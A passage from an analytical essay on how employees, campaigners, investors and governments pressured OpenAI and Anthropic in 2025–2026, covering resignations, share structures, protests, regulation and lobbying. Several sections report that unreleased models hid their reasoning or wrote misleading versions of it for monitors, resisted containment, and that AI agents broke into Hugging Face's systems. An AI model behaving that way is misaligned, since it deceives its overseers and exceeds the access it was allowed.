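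The former employees had much less formal power than the board, but they won because OpenAI could drop the clause without losing a product, a customer or any of its lead over its rivals. If it had refused, the story would have stayed in the news and every current employee would have seen that their own shares were at risk. In 2023, giving in to the board would have done more damage than resisting it, because employees and investors stood to lose billions if the board's decision held.

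The documents also mattered, because anyone could read the clause and see what was wrong with it, whereas the directors had offered only a phrase about candour. This time current staff also shared former staff's interest, since most of them would leave one day.

Changing the agreements removed one obstacle for people who wanted to warn about the models, though it did not make any model safer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for further commitments, including anonymous ways to report dangers to boards and regulators, and a promise not to punish people who went public if those channels failed. Their request led to no comparable reversal, though California's SB 53 later gave some whistleblowers at frontier developers legal protection.

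### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with seven posts on X, in which he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He added that executives who chose their words carefully for the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

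When he left, Anthropic lost one recently hired researcher. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that the researcher had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. Other accounts say he arrived in July, which would mean he worked there for about two months. He therefore gave up shares he had not yet earned, and he no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from Anthropic's troubles, but he accused both companies, so this is a poor reason to doubt him.

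He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Unlike the OpenAI documents, his testimony was about what his colleagues believed and where he thought competition would lead them, and an outsider can't check either by reading a contract.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His estimate of the risk is a personal judgement,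 but he is better placed to say whether a plan exists, because making one is his job.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post in five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI, and credited the difference to the current employees who had agreed with Coxon. That is plausible, though Coxon had other advantages. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken into outside computer systems.

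Coxon wanted American developers to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). The day after his essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

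The timing makes it tempting to credit Coxon with the new promise, but most of its ingredients were older than his resignation:

- The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei had signed, dated from July.
- METR's evaluators had started work inside Anthropic in August.
- Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.
- Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face.

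Amodei also did not offer the ban that Coxon had suggested. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The resignation may have brought the announcement forward or made it firmer, but nothing public shows that it caused the commitment.

The resignation's effect on lawmakers is also hard to trace. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but paddo noted that Sanders had already been drafting one. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks after the resignation. Nolan reported that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters that day.

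### What staff tell reporters

Anonymous employees take less risk than Coxon did, and more of them have spoken. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

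Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. The delay is more useful evidence because Anthropic actually did it, though nothing connects it to pressure from staff. Anthropic also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

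People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of a company's staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so 30 sources would be about 0.6% of them even if all 30 worked there. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. Frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, but fear of dismissal keeps some of the frightened ones quiet, so the share of worried staff could be higher or lower than the article suggests. The testimony is more useful where it is specific enough to check. For example, an outside evaluator with enough access could test whether a model writes misleading accounts of its reasoning.

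Nolan relied on a smaller group of three former Anthropic employees and two other people who knew the company. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. Former employees are more likely than current ones to have been unhappy, and hardly any company could grow from seven founders to 5,000 people without its culture changing. The article's harshest remark was a second-hand account of what an unknown number of people believe. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

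A survey of randomly chosen staff would be much better evidence, but none seems to exist. *Pacing the Frontier* has far more names than either article, but it is a petition, so it doesn't count the people who read it and disagreed. Signing it also didn't require much courage, because the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the petition addressed its demand to the government, not to the signatories' employers.

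*Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews from 2023 and early 2024 with 17 AI safety experts. Some of them thought the safety movement had made a mistake by supporting the leading AI companies and so intensifying the race. But the interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and the diversity of their opinions, not because they worked at a developer. An outside body could instead survey each developer's staff anonymously every year, asking whether they would release their employer's strongest model, and publish the percentage who would not.

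### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

In a dispute like OpenAI's, Anthropic's employees might not need to threaten to resign, because the company's rules give them a vote on some questions. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of ordinary shares, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

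| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | Vote on other matters put to shareholders generally |
| Founders (one Class F share) | Cast 50.1% of general votes, which also elect the other directors | Choose the majority of the board |
| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Vote on certain limited matters | Vote with these shares on anything else |
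| Public investors (Class A) | Cast one vote per share | Outvote the founders |
| Business partners, mainly (Class N) | Share in the company's profits | Vote, unless the law requires it |

Suppose the directors chosen by the trust want to hold back a model and Amodei insists on releasing it. If they vote together, they can dismiss him. The founders' 50.1% doesn't protect him directly, because it gives them no vote on those directors' seats. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A repeat of November 2023 could therefore end the same way, with employees voting instead of threatening to resign. If the employees sided with the trust, its decision would stand. In either case, public investors could not force the company to release the model.

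The trust can use its majority only if it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published a few weeks before the prospectus, described a board of seven seats, four of which the trust had the right to fill. One of those four had been empty since May. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote, even though the structure seemed designed to let the trust's directors outvote him.

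Outsiders also had to guess how secure the trust was. Its trustees elect their own successors, but loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under its governing agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he sees it as serving good governance more than AI safety. The directors it had chosen fit that view. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was once Microsoft's finance chief, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

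There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. It did not stop the company from dropping its promise to pause, for example. The trustees may have agreed with that decision or objected in private, so outsiders can't tell from the public record whether they are a strong check on management.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little to make its directors choose safety over profit. Delaware law doesn't let people harmed by an AI model sue the directors for giving the company's public purpose too little weight. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must together own a minimum stake of up to $2 million. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The law therefore helps directors who do choose safety to defend themselves against angry investors.

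### What shares do to dissent

If Anthropic's employees can decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, the incentives created by their shares matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer has $4 million in vested shares and will receive another $6 million over the next three years if she stays. If she criticises Anthropic in public and the share price falls by 1%, she loses $100,000. If Anthropic dismisses her for it, she loses $6 million, less whatever a new employer offers. The risk of dismissal should therefore deter her much more than the risk of a lower share price.

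The flotation affects the two parts of her wealth differently. Before it, she could sell her vested shares only when the company arranged a sale. From the spring of 2027, when most employees can start to sell freely, the $4 million will let her resign or risk dismissal without worrying about her mortgage. But a higher share price also makes leaving more expensive. If the price doubles, she gives up $12 million by resigning instead of $6 million. Employees thus have the strongest financial reason to stay when investors are most excited about what the company is building. (Those who have promised shares to charity have an unselfish reason to want a high price as well.)

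Many of the people with the largest vested stakes probably joined early, and Nolan says most early employees came from the AI safety community. These early employees may be the most likely to object to a reckless decision, and from 2027 they will be among the freest to leave. Albert Hirschman, who introduced the terms exit and voice, warned that an organisation can lose its best critics because the people who care most about its quality leave first. If Anthropic's early employees leave in large numbers, they will take their votes with them, and the trust could lose its most likely allies in a dispute with the founders.

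Coxon and Kokotajlo risked a lot of money to speak out, but their cases don't establish how common this is, because employees who stay quiet to protect their shares don't say so.

A stock market listing also gives staff some legal protection, because American law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report that investors were misled. An Anthropic engineer who knew that the company had lied to shareholders about a safeguard could therefore go to the financial regulator. But Anthropic has already warned investors of catastrophic risks, so an employee may struggle to find a danger it has concealed. The law also does little to help someone like Coxon, who believed that the company understood the danger and was going ahead anyway.

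## Cases of pressure from campaigners, investors and governments

People outside an AI company can put pressure on it by damaging its reputation, withholding money or using the law. Campaigners, pension officials and governments all tried to influence the leading developers in 2025 and 2026. Two state attorneys general got the most because OpenAI needed their consent to reorganise, while people whose consent no company needed got much less.

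### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In its campaign announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while selling it to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Constantin (2026) summarised these charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

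The charge about recursive self-improvement is well supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the prospectus, according to which Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but the signatories were unfair to say it did so "quietly", because its leaders explained the decision to *TIME*. Its record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it withheld support from California's SB 1047 until legislators had removed a provision letting the state sue developers for careless safety practices before a disaster had occurred. A year later it endorsed the milder SB 53.

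The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Oliver Hart, who helped write the economic model of exit and voice; Lawrence Lessig; several AI safety researchers; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Support may be wider, since some groups reportedly feared signing.

A coalition this broad could hardly agree on a specific demand. The signatories accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase acceptable both to people who want stricter laws and to people who want none. They didn't say what Anthropic should do instead. Anthony Aguirre, a signatory who runs the Future of Life Institute, was more specific in the institute's own announcement. He wanted Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

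The campaign had leverage over Anthropic because the company's reputation for safety helps it recruit and sell. A rival that promises little is harder to embarrass. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies, although MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East noted that it had led in five of the six areas of the institute's 2026 index. Both judgements could be right, since a company can have the best safeguards in the industry and still do the most to speed up the race. But if critics are harshest on the company with the best score, its rivals may decide that a reputation for safety isn't worth having.

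Another signatory, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more careful argument, writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He wasn't sure whether it is wrong to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that one would do it more safely than others. But he argued that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, outsiders should judge a developer that says it is trapped in a race partly by how hard it lobbies to end the race.

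### The first day of trading

On 19 November, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Police arrested four of them for blocking the doors, as KQED also reported in *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

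Protesters outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York had a wider range of complaints. Hendrix (2026) interviewed people worried about the climate, surveillance, jobs and the use of AI in hospitals for *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*. James Inniss, an organiser, said Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He expected an AI bubble to burst and wipe out people's retirement savings. Bryce Rogers, of Resisting Automated Disempowerment, was more concerned about the technology itself. He had read METR's report on Anthropic and still had more questions than answers. Police arrested at least four people there too, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026).

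One of those arrested demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for technology companies when the bubble burst. Anthropic could freeze only its own development, and bailouts are up to governments. The protesters' leverage was publicity, and that day they were competing for it with news of the largest share sale in history.

Dario Amodei answered the wider criticism in his remarks at the Nasdaq. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). Taken literally, this is a stronger promise than Anthropic's current safety policy. But Amodei named no threshold or outside judge, so it would be very hard to show that the company had broken the promise.

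The sale went ahead, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it and a simultaneous private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the next day at $88.91, and by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

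These prices are weak evidence of the campaign's effect. Anthropic set the offer price on the day the statement came out, when big investors had probably already placed their orders, and later price swings had many possible causes. It is also too soon to judge, because any harm the statement does to Anthropic may show up first in recruitment, as researchers turn down its offers, or in the bills that Congress considers in 2027.

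### Requests from pension officials

In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about the safety, governance and pace of its technology, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine, who oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). But the city's existing stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, according to CNBC, as relayed by the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. That is about 0.0006% of the company's value at the close of its first day of trading.

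Anthropic opened talks with Levine, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026). On 15 October, the day AFP published *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026), the company announced that it would give METR access similar to that of its own employees. Amodei had already promised this in September, so the announcement is not evidence of a concession to Levine. Anthropic went public five weeks after the announcement.

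Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Anthropic with more precise requests shortly before trading began. According to the Chinese site Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑* (2026), they wanted:

- an explanation of how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it had warned about
- an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and more information about the Long-Term Benefit Trust
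- a public report on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow and ability to pay its debts.

New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called these the bare minimum and said every AI company should show a similar commitment before selling shares to the public.

The report on delays would be especially useful because it would supply a number missing from the economic models of AI races. It would also help outsiders judge whether Anthropic could afford to pause, and make a later pause less of a shock to investors. Asking to end the founders' control is riskier. Shareholders could then punish caution as well as recklessness, and most of them will probably want growth.

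The officials could threaten to keep their funds out of the sale, but research on divestment suggests that such threats have little effect, and other investors were eager to buy. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, bought about $1 billion, according to Zinner. Some of the biggest public pension funds also stood to gain from the flotation, as Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution, but neither it nor the officials delayed the sale.

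In December, financial leaders from five U.S. states asked the companies that run stock indices to delay adding Anthropic, citing the volatility of SpaceX's shares (Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026)). Index funds have to buy whatever joins their index, so a delay would postpone a lot of automatic buying. But the officials' argument was about losses to investors, which Anthropic could address without making any model safer.

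### OpenAI's restructuring

State officials had achieved much more with OpenAI the year before. OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity controlled its for-profit business. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended this control and made it easier to raise money. Former employees, charities and academics asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene.

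Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Investors led by SoftBank could hold back up to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025, so a long lawsuit would have been expensive even if OpenAI had won.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talks with both attorneys general. In October they let a revised plan go ahead, with several conditions:

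- The charity appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can dismiss them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.
- The charity's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

These conditions changed who can overrule whom at OpenAI, something pension officials did not achieve at Anthropic. But nearly all the charity's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. And the committee's power will reduce risk only if its members are willing to use it.

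OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk, who was suing it over the same plan, and the campaigners' letters had given officials legal arguments against it. But OpenAI itself cited its talks with the attorneys general as a reason for changing course. The campaigners succeeded largely because they persuaded officials who could block the plan.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the US defence department pressed Anthropic to loosen its rules so that the department could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

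The Pentagon could cancel a contract worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. It also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which could do much more damage. Read broadly, the label would force every company that does business with the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products (Mathews 2026, *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*). The State and Treasury departments also said they would stop using Anthropic's products.

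Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its limits but thought America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic, and that the company had done the right thing even if it didn't. The largest investors mattered more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when he met the defence secretary, and the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution.

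Anthropic did not give in, and the department made a deal with OpenAI instead. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

The dispute also brought new customers to Anthropic. Within days Claude was the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, and the company reported a record number of sign-ups in a day. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion shortly before the dispute, and its stock market value in November was more than four times that. Demand for AI was rising quickly, so the increase may not be due to Anthropic's defiance.

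Refusing the defence department was easier for Anthropic than a long pause in training would be, because the contract was small and many customers admired the decision. A long pause would cost the company far more and please few of its customers. In February, at the height of the dispute with the department, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, partly because of competition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which covered both events, warned of a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

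The US government had more leverage over Anthropic than any campaigner or pension fund, and used it against two of the company's limits on the use of its AI. Some politicians also want Anthropic to talk less about danger. In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno urged Amodei to avoid alarmism and emphasize AI's benefits more, according to Li Dan's *共和党斥AI危险论* for Wallstreetcn. People who want governments to have more power over AI developers should therefore consider how a government that doesn't share their concerns would use that power.

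### Binding and voluntary rules

Governments can also push developers toward greater safety, but a company can ignore some of their measures without breaking the law.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Penalty for refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales in the EU |
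| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Hand over documents and testify | A court can enforce the demand |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None in law |

The EU's rules are the strongest of these. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

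The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like those in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside systems. If they are right, the EU can punish developers only for dangerous products.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. The companies have to answer its questions, but the law doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. It forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so a developer that boasts about its safeguards runs a greater legal risk than one that says nothing. This discourages companies from overstating how safe they are, but it may also discourage them from making promises that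 outsiders could hold them to.

The six companies in the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards exist. President Trump called the accord morally binding, while Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal said it was no substitute for regulation, according to Li. The audits could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because customers and insurers could then respond.

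Members of Congress have so far relied on requests. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent security failures. Both companies sent some information but less than the members had asked for, according to Casar's office in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. If the companies then hand over what they withheld in August, the most likely reason will be the threat of legal action.

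### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, though no law required it to. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

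OpenAI also changed how it trains models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

The two incidents therefore led to bigger changes in practice than any campaign against a frontier developer in 2026. They exposed specific faults for OpenAI to fix, and a pause for that purpose can end once the faults are fixed. Many campaigners want a pause until researchers can control much more powerful AI, which could take years. An incident can also hurt a company even if it does nothing in response. California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in November, NPR reported.

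Outside pressure may have played some part in OpenAI's pauses. The company announced the first pause eight days after the letter from Casar and his colleagues. The second began 12 days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and eight days after Amodei called for slower progress. But security failures are the simpler explanation, because Casar's letter was itself a response to them and OpenAI linked the second pause to a new one.

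Campaigners can't predict when accidents will happen, but they can prepare a specific demand for the weeks after one, when managers and legislators are most willing to listen. For example, they could demand that companies keep training systems off the internet, which a company can do quickly and an inspector can check. But waiting for accidents is a bad strategy for catastrophic risk, because the first big one could be too large for anyone to learn from.

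### How companies press back

Developers also try to influence the governments that might regulate them. In their October letter, Warren and Blumenthal used press reports to describe how a federal plan for testing AI models had changed. According to Li's summary, a May 2026 draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of each frontier model, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model it considered too dangerous.

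Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the scheme voluntary and narrowed its scope. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly raised concerns with Trump, and the testing window fell from 90 days to 30. The senators demanded records of these conversations by 19 October. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes the letter as part of a sustained push for answers.

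If this account is accurate, Anthropic helped to defeat a rule that would also have applied to its American rivals. That is hard to reconcile with its argument that it can slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic may have objected to details, such as the length of the delay, and its leaders' views may have changed between May and September. The records that the senators requested could show which explanation is right.

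The industry's leaders and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Federal filings show that the Brockmans also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

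On these early figures, Leading the Future and Meta had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the opposing group, Public First Action. The comparison leaves out that group's other donors and any money given later in the campaign.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. By February 2026 the group had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, and Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. Whether or not the advertisements hurt Bores, they may deter other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, because those legislators can see that they might be targeted too.

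The companies spend less on lobbying than on elections. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, only part of it on AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. The reports don't show what position a company took on a particular bill. In October 2026 a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked, and the Future of Life Institute complained that the bill would weaken state efforts and do too little about catastrophic risk.

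Few other supporters of AI regulation could afford a $20 million donation like Anthropic's, which helps the case for engagement. But the money may also give Anthropic more say over which regulations pass. If legislators it helped elect voted for a strict safety law that its lobbyists opposed, that would be good evidence that the donation had done more than increase Anthropic's own influence.

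## Cases of donors who profit from AI development

Several people who feared AI gave AI developers early funding, hoping to make the companies more careful. Some of these backers have since profited from AI. The developers' founders and staff may soon give away far more than any of these backers.

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the research the money would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment and future policy problems.

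Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but it is much less clear that its seat on OpenAI's board gave it any say in what OpenAI became.

OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships alongside its reasons for the grant, so readers could take them into account, but no independent reviewer had assessed whether the grant was a good idea.

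OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, which made Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant look small. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. But most of the billion never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The grant was roughly a fifth of that total, so OpenAI probably wanted the money too.

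If the money mattered, it may have sped up the race. One defender, who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, argued years later that without the grant OpenAI would have run short sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019. A sceptic replied that training new kinds of model is partly luck, so more money buys more chances of a breakthrough. If, to use invented numbers, each $1 million experiment had a 1% chance of producing one, OpenAI would have a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough with $100 million and a 73% chance with $130 million. The underlying disagreement is about whether investors would have replaced the grant's $30 million. If they would have, the chance would be 73% with or without the grant.

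Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The same defender wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Someone else recalled hearing that his seat had led to good changes, which confidentiality agreements kept secret. Outsiders can't check either account. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

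Any leverage Open Philanthropy gained by funding OpenAI was mostly gone after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, a hundred times what Open Philanthropy paid each year. Directors' votes were still legally binding, however. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted two years later to dismiss Sam Altman. If the grant helped her join the board, it contributed to the most serious attempt so far to overrule a frontier developer's chief executive, though the attempt failed.

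### Three investors and what they got

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought the company in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He hoped that investors who worried about safety could influence the companies and would take the place of those who didn't.

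In 2023 he told Semafor that he thought this strategy had failed. He praised Anthropic for taking safety more seriously than its rivals but wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building such systems. That spring he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but none of them did.

Tallinn's influence over Anthropic and his responsibility for the AI race both depend on how much the company needed his money. If other investors would have given it the same money on the same terms, he had little to bargain with and did little to speed up AI. His investment then mainly changed who collected the profit, which still matters because he gives safety groups tens of millions of dollars a year. If Anthropic badly needed investors like him in 2021, he could have insisted on conditions, but he also did more to bring another competitor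 into the race.

Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor in Anthropic and became a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that he had earlier donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every frontier developer should slow down.

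Moskovitz's investment gave him access to Anthropic and a stake now worth billions, but he doesn't think it made the company more restrained. A spokesman for him and his wife declined to name the nonprofit that has held the stake since early 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic shares fund any safety group.

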